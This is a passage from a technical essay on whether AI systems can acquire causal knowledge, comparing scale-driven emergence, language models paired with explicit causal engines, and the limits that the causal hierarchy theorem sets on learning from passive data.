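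Training may also fail to reach the right answer. *Convergence Towards World-Models*, an essay on how feedback shapes a system, agrees with Pietsch that selection builds knowledge of the environment's causal structure into the system, but adds that a rule based on a good proxy can become so well established that a better rule never displaces it. Once a network predicts wet streets from raincoats, only the 5% of cases it still gets wrong push it towards using rain instead.

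Pietsch's account is most convincing where the text mentions the real cause along with other possible causes and describes cases in which they vary separately. Much writing about science and medicine does this, because the authors were trying to separate causes themselves.

### Acting and observing the results

A system that acts can obtain comparisons that nobody has written down. Silver and Sutton expect experience from acting to become the main source of training data, far exceeding what people have produced. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs, mostly written by human mathematicians, and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. They also imagine a health assistant that predicts how recommending a gym would affect a user's sleep and heart rate, then uses the measurements to correct its world model.

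Acting helps because the adjustment formula needs a record of every direct cause of the treatment. Someone reading a clinic's files may not know why the doctors treated one patient and not another. If an AI system chooses the treatment, everything that influenced its choice was in its input, apart from the randomness in how it picks its output. The system can adjust for that input, as long as someone saves it and the system sometimes chooses differently in similar cases.

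By late 2026, AI systems had gone from winning medals in school mathematics competitions to proving long-standing open conjectures, and they could complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The mathematical results are remarkable but provide little evidence about causal understanding. A theorem follows from its axioms regardless of what anyone does, and no unmeasured confounder can make a valid proof misleading. Sutton made a similar point when he told Patel that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

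Software is better evidence. A model looking for a bug can change one line, run the program again on the same input and see whether the error disappears. Everything else stays the same, which is the homogeneity that Pietsch's method requires. The model can even answer a counterfactual question by rerunning the case that failed. Systems that do this reliably over long tasks are finding causes without being given a causal graph. But few other settings allow such cheap, exact and easily undone experiments.

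Models have done less well at other kinds of reasoning. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists weak causal grounding and poor performance on data unlike the training data among the recurring failures. Most of those papers date from 2025 or earlier, so they describe older models. Anand and colleagues also attribute reasoning to a combination of scale, tools, external memory and training signals, which makes it harder to credit scale for later successes.

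Sutskever has become more doubtful about scale alone. In the 2025 interview, he said that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but avoids mistakes that the model makes. The emergence view can still hold if data and computation are plentiful, but it is of little help to anyone who wants a system that learns from few examples.

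### Does the bitter lesson apply to causal structure?

Sutton argues from a historical pattern in which building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning instead. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

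Sutton concludes that designers should stop building in simple ideas about things such as space, objects and symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover them. He doesn't list causation, but a fixed set of causal variables seems to be the same kind of built-in idea.

The winning systems still contained some designed structure. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image and so assumes that a shape looks the same wherever it appears. Sutskever says in the lecture that most architecture changes make little difference because the old network can simulate the new one, but that the move from recurrent networks to the transformer was a rare exception and brought a big improvement.

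Chess is an awkward example for the emergence view, because a program that searches through future positions needs to know what each move does to the board, and the programmers supplied all of that as the rules of the game. The researchers whose approach lost in 1997 had relied on human understanding of chess instead of massive search, but the winning program still contained a hand-written model of actions and their consequences. Supporters of the view can reply that a program can learn this model too. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and Go without being given the rules, although it learned by playing millions of games rather than by reading about them.

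A causal design also need not contain human knowledge of a particular subject. Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered, as a graph drawn by a doctor does. A training objective that rewards a network for finding mechanisms that change separately is closer to the general methods he recommends. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that the lesson leaves room for "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation, and describes language models as both a positive and a negative example of it. They absorbed enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on a finite stock of human writing. The lesson is therefore a stronger objection to CausalWM's choice of optical flow and geometry than to causal representation learning in general. The general methods have not yet been shown to scale, and so far they have struggled even with a simple system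 of a lamp and two filters.

A deeper difference is that causal structure, unlike the features that lost to scale, can be missing from the data. Knowledge of phonemes saved a speech recogniser from having to learn something already in the recordings, so more data and computation made that knowledge unnecessary. But the clinic's table doesn't contain the direction of the causal arrow, and more computation can't supply it. In Go, more computation did produce new information, because the program could play more games and record who won.

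A defender of emergence can answer that the system could get the missing information without its designer, by running a trial or by reading that doctors grade severity before they prescribe. This is a good answer for software, games and many robots, where experiments are easy to run. It is weaker for medicine and economics, where the system often can't experiment and has to trust what people have written about the causes. The causal assumptions then still come from people, but through the training text, where nobody has to state them openly.

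History is also a limited guide because Sutton's essay lists only victories for general methods and omits the cases in which built-in structure survived. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks what range of problems the lesson applies to. The four cases justify betting against hand-drawn causal graphs as the main route to a more capable general AI, but they don't show whether people could check such a system, because the contests measured only performance. Sutton regards the contents of minds as irredeemably complex and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, a causal model that emerges from scale may work very well and still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

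## The case for joining a language model to an explicit causal model

A third group would keep the large language model and attach an explicit causal model. The language model handles words and messy data, and a separate program, the causal engine, uses fixed rules to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding causal variables in raw data such as pixels, because a language model already has words for severity and treatment. A doctor could also read the causal assumptions.

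### Pearl's division of labour

Pearl suggested such a combination to The Peterman Post. He would use language models for the lowest level of his ladder of causation and add one calculus for interventions and another for counterfactuals. He sees no obstacle to such a system reaching AGI.

In this scheme, the language model estimates the properties of a whole population from a limited sample. In the clinic, counting is enough for this: 200 of the 400 severe patients who had the treatment recovered, so the recovery rate is 50%, give or take about 5 points. But with 30 yes-or-no variables, there would be about a billion kinds of patient, most of them with no records, and the estimates would have to come from patients who were similar in some way. Large networks are good at this kind of estimation. The calculi then use a graph based at least partly on human judgment to turn the estimates into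 answers about actions.

In many of the systems researchers have built, the language model instead proposes the graph, and ordinary statistical software does the estimating. The causal judgments therefore come from the language model rather than directly from a person.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose the clinic's manager asks whether to treat everybody. The language model turns the question into a formula, P(Y | do(X = 1)), and draws a graph from the column headings and the doctors' notes. The engine then checks whether the effect is identifiable, meaning that the recorded data and the graph together allow only one answer. It can do this by looking for back-door paths, which are routes between treatment and recovery that start with an arrow into treatment. The clinic's graph has one, treatment ← severity → recovery, and holding severity fixed blocks it. The clinic recorded severity,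 so the engine can apply the adjustment formula, which gives 70% recovery with treatment and 50% without. The language model reports these rates to the manager.

Errors can enter at almost every step.

| Step | Done by | Possible error | What the manager hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the question | Language model | Asks how treated patients fared, instead of what would happen if everyone had the treatment | 58% with treatment, 62% without |
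| Draw the graph | Language model | Reverses the arrow between severity and treatment | 58% with treatment, 62% without |
| Decide whether the effect is identifiable | Engine | None, if the graph is right and the software works | |
| Estimate the effect | Engine | Chance variation among 1,000 patients | Each figure may be off by about 5 points |
| Report the result | Language model | Omits the assumptions | 70% and 50%, with no hint that they depend on a graph |

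The first two errors produce the same wrong answer, and the engine's arithmetic is perfect in both cases.

Suppose the clinic never recorded severity. If the language model includes severity in the graph, the engine cannot block the back-door path, so it will not return a single figure, but it can still give limits. Of the 1,000 patients, 290 had the treatment and recovered, and nobody knows how the 500 untreated patients would have done with it. Between 290 and 790 would therefore recover if everyone had the treatment. If the language model leaves severity out, the engine returns 58% without any warning. An engine's ability to identify questions that the data cannot answer is one of its main attractions, but it works only if the language model includes the unrecorded variable in the graph.

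Researchers have built several versions of this pipeline. In *CausalAgent* (2026), a language model chooses an algorithm to infer the graph from the data, and another agent writes up the findings and their limitations. One of the available algorithms, called PC, removes the line between two variables if the data show them to be independent, either outright or with other variables held fixed. It then directs the remaining lines wherever the test results determine the direction. On the clinic's 1,000 records, PC would wrongly remove the line between treatment and recovery, because the recovery rates with and without treatment, 58% and 62%, are too close to differ significantly at the usual threshold. It would then wrongly conclude that treatment and recovery both cause severity. With many more patients and the same rates, it would keep all three lines but direct none of them, so the directions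 would have to come from another source. *Technical Report: Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot* (2025) describes a system that ends each session with a list of the assumptions it made, so that the user can remove the wrong ones.

### Can a language model be trusted with the graph?

Sceptics object that the graph may be no more reliable than the model that wrote it. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models may assist in causal discovery but should not make the decisions. It lists many studies in which researchers gave a model's graph to a discovery algorithm as a starting point. The algorithm can then use data to correct the model's graph, but only where the data can distinguish between two graphs, which the clinic's records cannot.

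People can also check the graph. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), a study of hospital care, notes that single prompts have been shown to work only for graphs of up to five variables in well-understood settings. Its pipeline instead calls a language model five times and requires it to support what it writes with quotes from the patient's chart. The software then checks that the graph is valid, and people can compare it with the patient's record on screen. The method needs substantially more expert input than older ones, which offsets some of the labour the language model was supposed to save.

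A language model can make mistakes even when copying down a causal model that a text already contains. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to turn the rules of a stroke severity scale into a program. It got the structure right in 52 of 100 attempts when it added one variable at a time, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. Adding one variable at a time, it got the structure of two small medical networks right in 84 and 74 of 100 attempts. Larger models do better, but they also face harder tasks, since few texts state their causal assumptions as completely as a scoring manual does.

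Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, measured how much of the error comes from the graph. Each of their logic puzzles lists which lettered variables correlate and which are independent, then states a claim, such as that A and C have a common effect. The correct answer is yes only if the claim holds in every graph that fits the list. The researchers had the model fill in a form with the graph's lines and arrows, leaving a line without an arrowhead wherever the fitting graphs differ on its direction, and then answer the question from the form without an outside solver.

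For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the F1 score from 77.5 to 86.5 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of true claims the model accepts with the share of its accepted claims that are true.) The form seems to matter, because when the model wrote the same analysis as ordinary prose before answering, its score fell from 73.0 to 67.6 in a single run. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's graphs with correct ones, most of the remaining errors disappeared. This supports the sceptics, since the graphs were the main source of error even in puzzles that contain all the information needed to draw them. But it also means most of the errors came from the graphs, which a person or a program can inspect.

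### Graphs that come from an agent's own actions

An agent can learn part of the causal graph by watching what its actions change. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) presents CausalCompose, a system for agents that work through several connected modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. Each module logs what the agent did and what changed. CausalCompose looks for cases where an action in one module is followed by a change in another, checks the direction and delay, and draws an arrow between the two. When the language model later proposes an action, CausalCompose checks that its prerequisites are in place and predicts its effects. If a prerequisite is missing or the effects conflict, it sends the action back for revision. After an action is carried out, it compares the prediction with what happened.

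Song and Cai prove that the chance of missing a true arrow falls exponentially with the number of trials. Suppose there are ten true arrows, the agent takes the relevant action in half the trials, and the system detects half of the responses. Then 22 trials per arrow give at least a 95% chance of finding all ten. But the theorem does not cover false arrows, and the formal rule keeps an arrow after a single match. If two unconnected modules seemed to respond to each other by coincidence in 5% of trials, 22 trials would produce a false arrow between them about two-thirds of the time.

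The table compares CausalCompose with an agent that had no world model, one that predicted from past sequences of events, and one that received the true causal graph. It gives the percentage of tasks each completed in two customer-service settings and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

| | No world model | Sequence model | True graph | CausalCompose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service | 38.1 | 33.3 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
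| Airline service | 18.2 | 33.3 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Household chores | 41.8 | 37.3 | 42.5 | 49.6 |

The agent with the true graph did worse than CausalCompose in all three settings, and worse than the sequence model on airline tasks, so having the right graph was evidently not enough. In a separate test on the customer-service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% for the agent with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for one with a discovered graph, without changing either graph. Song and Cai conclude that causal knowledge helps in dialogue once the agent sees the relevant dependency in a usable form when it makes a decision. They don't report results for highlighting the goal without a graph, so some of this gain may have nothing to do with causation.

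Song and Cai also report the clearest gains in structured tool use, where one step directly determines which others are valid. The retail result fits this, but on API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark, the success rate rose only from 3.6% to 4.6% with a discovered graph. These numbers are rough. Many of the retail scores are whole multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some runs had only about 21 tasks, each worth nearly 5 percentage points. Song and Cai call the agent results diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

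Their theory gives a reason to expect that even a stronger sequence model would need causal information. If a hidden factor influences both the recorded actions and their results, a predictor trained on the records cannot reduce its error about interventions below a certain level, however much data it has. In a simulation, strengthening the hidden factor raised the sequence model's mean squared error from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.04. This limit applies mainly to agents that learn from records of other people's actions, since an agent can adjust for whatever influenced its own choices.

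### Causal simulators as teachers

In CauSim, Astorga and colleagues used causal models to train a language model instead of attaching a causal model to it. Language models write small structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time, up to ten. Running these programs gives answers about interventions and counterfactuals that real data can't supply. For an intervention, the researchers fix one variable and run the program. For a counterfactual, the software searches for settings of the random terms that reproduce what happened, then makes the change and reruns the program with those settings.

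The researchers gave the variables meaningless four-letter names so that the model could not rely on memorised facts. They had Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model, attempt questions about simulators of increasing size and fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer. Its accuracy on new simulators of the same kind rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, close to the 44.7% of GPT-5.5, a far more capable model. On simulators with medical variables, its accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, but GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from training on simulators it had written itself as from training on simulators written by GPT-5.

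The questions state every mechanism, so they test whether a language model can work out the consequences of a given causal model. It could do well on them and still be poor at finding causes. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* reports less encouraging results on how well such training transfers. Its models learned individual mechanisms from synthetic causal worlds but struggled to combine them into new chains or apply them to new structures.

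CauSim also lacks one of the main attractions of a hybrid, an explicit graph that the user can inspect. After training, the simulators are gone and the user has an ordinary language model, though perhaps a more capable one.

### Checking a model's causal algebra

A causal engine can also grade a language model's answers. Some benchmarks compare the model's formula with the official answer symbol by symbol, which can reject a correct formula that is written differently. In the clinic, P(Y | do(X), Z) equals P(Y | X, Z), because among patients of the same severity, nothing that affects recovery influenced who got the treatment. P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | X) look just as similar, but for treatment the first is 70% and the second is 58%.

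He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program called DoVerifier to tell such cases apart. It uses the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting formulas about interventions, along with ordinary probability theory. Each rule permits a change only if the graph meets a certain condition:

1. An observation can be added or dropped if it is irrelevant to the outcome once the other terms are known.
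2. An intervention can be exchanged for an observation if no back-door path remains open. This gives the clinic's equality.
3. An intervention can be added or dropped if it has no effect on the outcome. For example, P(weather | do(barometer reading)) is simply P(weather).

DoVerifier starts from one formula and makes every permitted change, then does the same to each result, until it reaches the other formula or a step limit. If it reaches the other formula, the steps form a proof that the two are equal under that graph. It judged all of more than 10,000 artificial pairs of formulas correctly. It was then used to check four small language models' answers to CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that each method accepted, and the percentage DoVerifier accepted after the models revised them.

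| | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 | 98 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 | 87 |

Exact matching had missed more than a third of Mistral's correct answers. GPT-4o was an unreliable substitute. For two of the models, it accepted fewer answers than exact matching did, so it must have rejected some that were identical to the key. For the last column, a program looked for likely mistakes, such as holding fixed a variable that lies between the treatment and the outcome, and each model got one chance to revise. The researchers caution that some of this improvement may come from simply asking again.

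DoVerifier cannot repair a wrong graph, and the graph may come from the same language model as the formula. If that model reversed the clinic's arrow, DoVerifier would prove that P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X) and certify 58% as the recovery rate if everyone had the treatment. Its formal language also covers only single probabilities, so it cannot express the adjustment formula the clinic needs, which is a sum of products.

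### Does a stronger model still need the engine?

People who expect causal understanding to emerge from scale can object that a stronger model will do the engine's work itself. Some evidence supports this. Writing out the graph raised the F1 score by 20.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and by 9.0 for the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 3.2 for GPT-5.4-mini, which already scored 85.4 without it. He et al. also report that some frontier models score almost perfectly on CLadder.

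But those problems are small, and explicit structure seems to help more as problems grow. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.2 points on puzzles with five variables and 11.9 on puzzles with six. GPT-5.5 got more than half of CauSim's nonsense questions wrong, although running the simulator answers every one.

A frontier model in late 2026 could write such a simulator for the clinic, run it and read off the 70%. The objection would then be right about the designers' work but wrong about the engine, because the model would be using one that nobody had built in. A model may also lack more than the ability to calculate. *CauProphet* (2026), an agent with several causal components, did worse without the ones that form and revise causal beliefs, even though it kept its tools for causal computation.

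An explicit graph can make an answer easier to verify even if it doesn't improve accuracy, provided that the answer depends on the graph. Sun and colleagues tested this dependence by hiding the original puzzle and swapping in a valid graph that implied the opposite answer. Qwen3.5-27B changed its answer in 90% of cases, but with the puzzle hidden, it had only the graph to work from. A stronger model that can see the whole problem might write a plausible graph but reach its answer without using it. If an engine computes the answer from the graph, the figure it returns does depend on the graph, but the language model still has to report that figure faithfully.

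## Can causal knowledge be learned from text and passive data?

Most training data are passive, meaning the learner did not influence the events they describe. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can conclude from passive data that contain only observations. But passive data can also contain other people's experiments and explanations, and much of the dispute about language models is about the difference between these two kinds of passive data.

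### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues consider all structural causal models with the same finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many values. The models have no causal loops but may include hidden common causes. Two models agree at a level of the ladder if every question at that level has the same answer in both. For a given model, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. The answers at the lower level would then be enough to work out those at the higher level.

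According to the theorem, the models in which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of a collapse. The exceptions all concern counterfactuals. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y copies X, experiments settle every counterfactual as well. Observations never settle all questions about interventions, a result that also appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021).

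The proof is short for two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. It uses two hidden fair coins, A and B, each worth 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In the "no effect" model, X copies A and Y copies B. In the "effect" model, X is 1 when the coins match and 0 otherwise, and Y copies A, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1, A is 0 and B is 1.

| A, B | No effect: X, Y observed | Effect: X, Y observed | No effect: Y under do(X = 1) | Effect: Y under do(X = 1) |
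|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models give each of the four combinations of X and Y a probability of 1/4, so no amount of observation can distinguish the models. But under do(X = 1), Y is 1 half the time in one model and three-quarters of the time in the other. The exception never shows up in observations, because X is naturally 1 only when the coins match, but it shows up under the intervention, which sets X to 1 even when they differ.

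The same trick works for any two yes-or-no variables. If X is treatment and Y is recovery, the data don't show how the untreated patients would have done with treatment, so a model can give them any outcomes at all. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) can therefore lie anywhere between P(X = 1, Y = 1) and P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0). For the coins this range is 1/4 to 3/4. For the clinic without its severity records it is 29% to 79%, the limits that a causal engine would report. Every model thus has a rival with the same observations and a different answer about treatment. (If everybody had the treatment, the argument applies to withholding it.)

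### Ways round the theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. It compares a model with every possible rival, and additional assumptions or data can exclude some of them. They quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's version of the principle: "no causes-in, no causes-out". There are four main ways to supply this causal input.

| What excludes the rivals | What it assumes | How it could fail in the clinic |
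|---|---|---|
| A restriction on the form of the mechanisms | The mechanisms have that form, usually with no hidden common causes | Nobody recorded severity |
| Data from several environments | Certain mechanisms are the same in all of them | Another clinic uses a lower threshold for "severe" |
| Recorded experiments | The record shows how people assigned the treatment, and the results carry over | The trial excluded elderly patients |
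| The system's own experiments | No hidden cause of the outcome influences its choices, and it observes what follows | Nobody tells the system who recovered |

Data can reveal which of two variables is the cause if we assume that the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise. Suppose X and the noise are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is their sum. The possible pairs (X, Y) are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). If X is the cause, subtracting X from Y should leave independent noise, and it does, because the remainder is +1 or −1 equally often whatever X is. If Y is the cause, subtracting the best straight-line prediction of X, which is Y/2, from X should also leave independent noise. But that remainder is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0, so it depends on Y. Only the arrow from X to Y fits. A method called LiNGAM uses this asymmetry.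 *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig et al., 2023) suggests that LiNGAM could infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature. The method fails if the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), because both directions then fit equally well.

A weaker assumption, faithfulness, excludes models in which causal influences cancel exactly. It would rule out the "effect" model above, where X affects Y but the two are independent in the data. With this assumption, researchers can often recover parts of a graph from observations, though not the direction of every arrow.

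Comparing environments also relies on a causal assumption, though it may look purely statistical. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), which examines what hospital records can reveal about patients' physiology, makes this explicit. Saying that the same biological mechanism operates at every hospital means that setting a patient's physiological state would have the same effect on the outcome at each of them. That is a claim about interventions, and the records alone can't establish it.

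### When predictive training recovers the right variables

These assumptions also matter for world models that learn by prediction. LeCun, who would let a network choose its own variables, has promoted the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of a video's next frame instead of its pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves when one version, LeJEPA, recovers the variables that produced the images.

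In this set-up, a few hidden variables, such as the positions of objects, produce each image through an unknown process. An encoder turns the image into a list with as many values as there are hidden variables. Training rewards the encoder for giving similar lists to related images, such as successive frames. Training also requires the values to have independent Gaussian distributions across many images, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same list.

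Suppose each hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value in the next frame. If the encoder's output is a linear function of the hidden variables, it will have the same correlation. A quadratic part of the output has a correlation of only 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic part 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion makes successive outputs less similar, so the best encoder is linear. A linear encoder that also meets the Gaussian requirement recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection.

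The theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, that each evolves separately with added noise, and that their overall distribution doesn't change. Klindt and colleagues also proved that within a broad class of such worlds, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee, so LeJEPA's guarantee depends on the same distribution that makes LiNGAM fail.

This is an advance for learning by prediction, but it doesn't recover causal structure. In the earlier example of a finger and a cube, a network could store the sum and difference of their positions instead of the positions themselves. With suitable scaling, that is a rotation combined with a reflection, so nothing in LeJEPA favors the separate positions. The assumptions also rule out a finger that pushes a cube, since they require each variable to evolve on its own. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner works equally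 well with rotated variables if its cost function depends only on quantities that rotation preserves, such as distance to a goal. A person would find the rotated variables much harder to interpret. Klindt and colleagues leave actions and causal graphs to future work.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the encoder recovered as many as 4,096 variables almost perfectly. A harder test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. A linear map accounted for up to 95% of the variation when the researchers drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50% when a controller moved the arm in pursuit of goals. The controller's movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. But people and robots usually act for a purpose, so most recorded behaviour probably resembles the controller's.

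Researchers have begun to address the rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) stresses that accurate prediction doesn't generally recover the causal states behind the data, and identifies conditions under which a JEPA that also receives the actions can recover each state separately. *DSReg* (2026) also aims to recover each variable separately, up to order and sign.

### Causal knowledge in text

In 2018, Pearl argued that answering a question at one level of the ladder requires information from that level or above, and that learning from data alone kept machines at the lowest level. After trying ChatGPT, he told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had to reconsider his argument because he had overlooked that the training text might itself contain causal information. A program can repeat that information without being trained on any of the underlying data.

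This doesn't contradict the theorem. A sentence reporting that the clinic's doctors graded severity before prescribing anything supplies the causal assumption missing from the clinic's table, even though the network is trained only to predict its tokens. The theorem still applies to the writing itself, because observing text doesn't determine what people would write if, say, a drug company started paying them.

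Pearl compares learning causal knowledge from text with learning from teachers who can't experiment but who learned from teachers who read books. On this account, a language model depends on people who already had causal models, and it inherits their mistakes. Zečević and colleagues discuss a correlation of 0.79 across countries between chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates per head, which national wealth probably explains. A network trained on this explanation acquires a useful causal claim, but if its training text says only that chocolate makes people clever, it acquires a false one.

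Pearl tested ChatGPT with a story in which a captain signals a firing squad, two soldiers fire and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one soldier had not fired. ChatGPT's first answers were off topic, but after several prompts it explained that the other soldier's shot would have been enough to kill the prisoner. Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need the same prompting for a story about inoculations with the same structure. He was judging the chatbots of 2023, and later models are much better at following such stories.

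### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević and colleagues take a similar view of where the knowledge comes from, but explain in more detail how models use it. They define a meta structural causal model as one whose variables include causal facts about other systems. For example, the fact that altitude affects temperature may be a variable in a model of what encyclopaedias contain. A language model can learn how such facts correlate in text and use those correlations to answer a question about altitude and temperature correctly. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only by exploiting correlations of this kind. They call a model that does only this a "causal parrot", because it recites causal knowledge in its training data.

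Pearl's account is similar, since he also said that ChatGPT lacked a causal model. But Zečević and colleagues go further and conclude that language models "cannot be causal". This fits poorly with their own definition, which counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right fact about an intervention, wherever that fact came from. A language model could meet that standard for many questions. Their conclusion seems to rest on a different idea, that understanding a relationship requires inferring it from measurements instead of reading about it. That would mean most people don't understand most of the causal facts they know.

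It matters more to a user whether the model can handle a system that nobody has described. Given a new machine with five unlabelled dials, a model that can only repeat causal claims from its training text would have nothing to repeat, but one that had learned from text how to investigate machines could turn one dial at a time to see what each one does.

Even when a language model recites a causal claim correctly, the claim is hard to check. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) points out that the value of a causal conclusion depends on knowing which assumptions, data and methods justify it, while a language model learns to predict patterns in text. If a model outputs the claim that severity affects treatment, the source may be a trial, a textbook or a common misconception, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

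### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a network trained entirely on records of an expert's behaviour could do more than recite its training data. In each record, a different causal graph linked five variables, A to E. The expert changed each variable in turn and observed the results. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best intervention. The network learned to predict the expert's actions but took none of its own during training.

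The training records excluded any system in which D affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the network new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and let it act. It carried out the experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations missing from the training data.

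The theorem allows this because the training data weren't purely observational and the network could intervene during the test. The network learned a procedure for finding causes from the records, then used its own experiments to learn the facts about each new system. It failed when it could only watch during the test. Lampinen and colleagues argue that critics such as Pearl had treated passive data as always observational. They note that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

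Explanations made a large difference. In another task, the network had to learn whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. In one version, the rewarded training object was always unique in all three features, so the rewards couldn't show which one mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape or texture later chose the object that was unique in whichever feature the explanations mentioned.

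The researchers also tried a text version of the experimental task on Chinchilla 70B, without fine-tuning it. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features, such as colour and shape, were relevant. Chinchilla could solve a new case, in which the third feature mattered, only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. This result is evidence against the strongest version of the parrot view, although the researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, and the model had only a few experiments to choose from.

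Active learning can still work better than passive learning, and Lampinen and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) gives a recent example in people. Adults in earlier studies did badly at detecting rules in which two objects together produce an effect, but adults who could choose which objects to test did well, and they needed relatively few tests. The earlier failures apparently came from the evidence the researchers had shown participants.

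Since 2023, developers have moved away from purely passive training, and research has followed. *ACED-Bench* (2026), for example, tests how language-model agents gather causal evidence and act on it. The 2023 experiments are therefore now most useful as evidence about what a model can learn from text alone before it starts to act.

### Passive inference and active queries

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that ordinary training can't make a language model reliable at inferring graphs from statistics. Their theorem concerns predictors that use a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. If two cases are almost identical by that measure, the difference between their scores can't exceed

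B κ √(2δ)

where B limits the size of the predictor's weights, κ limits the size of its representations, and δ is small when the cases are similar. Descriptions of two graphs may differ in only a few words, and Roy and Parbhoo show that δ then shrinks in proportion to 1/d² for graphs with d variables. The largest possible difference in scores therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/d. With 24 variables, it is a quarter of what it was with six.

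The theorem covers networks in the "lazy" regime, where training changes the network so little that its measure of similarity stays roughly constant. A network that learns new internal features can learn to distinguish similar cases. A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-5.4-mini did well on similar puzzles from Sun and colleagues even without writing out a graph, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier, at least for small graphs.

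Roy and Parbhoo's alternative, A-CBO, divides the problem into smaller questions. A language model proposes several graphs. A separate program then finds a question for which the graphs imply different answers, such as whether C would change if someone set A, and asks the same model. The program assumes each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and updates the probabilities of the graphs by Bayes' rule. If two graphs start out equally likely, one answer makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the graph it supports, and a second answer supporting the same graph makes them 81 to 1.

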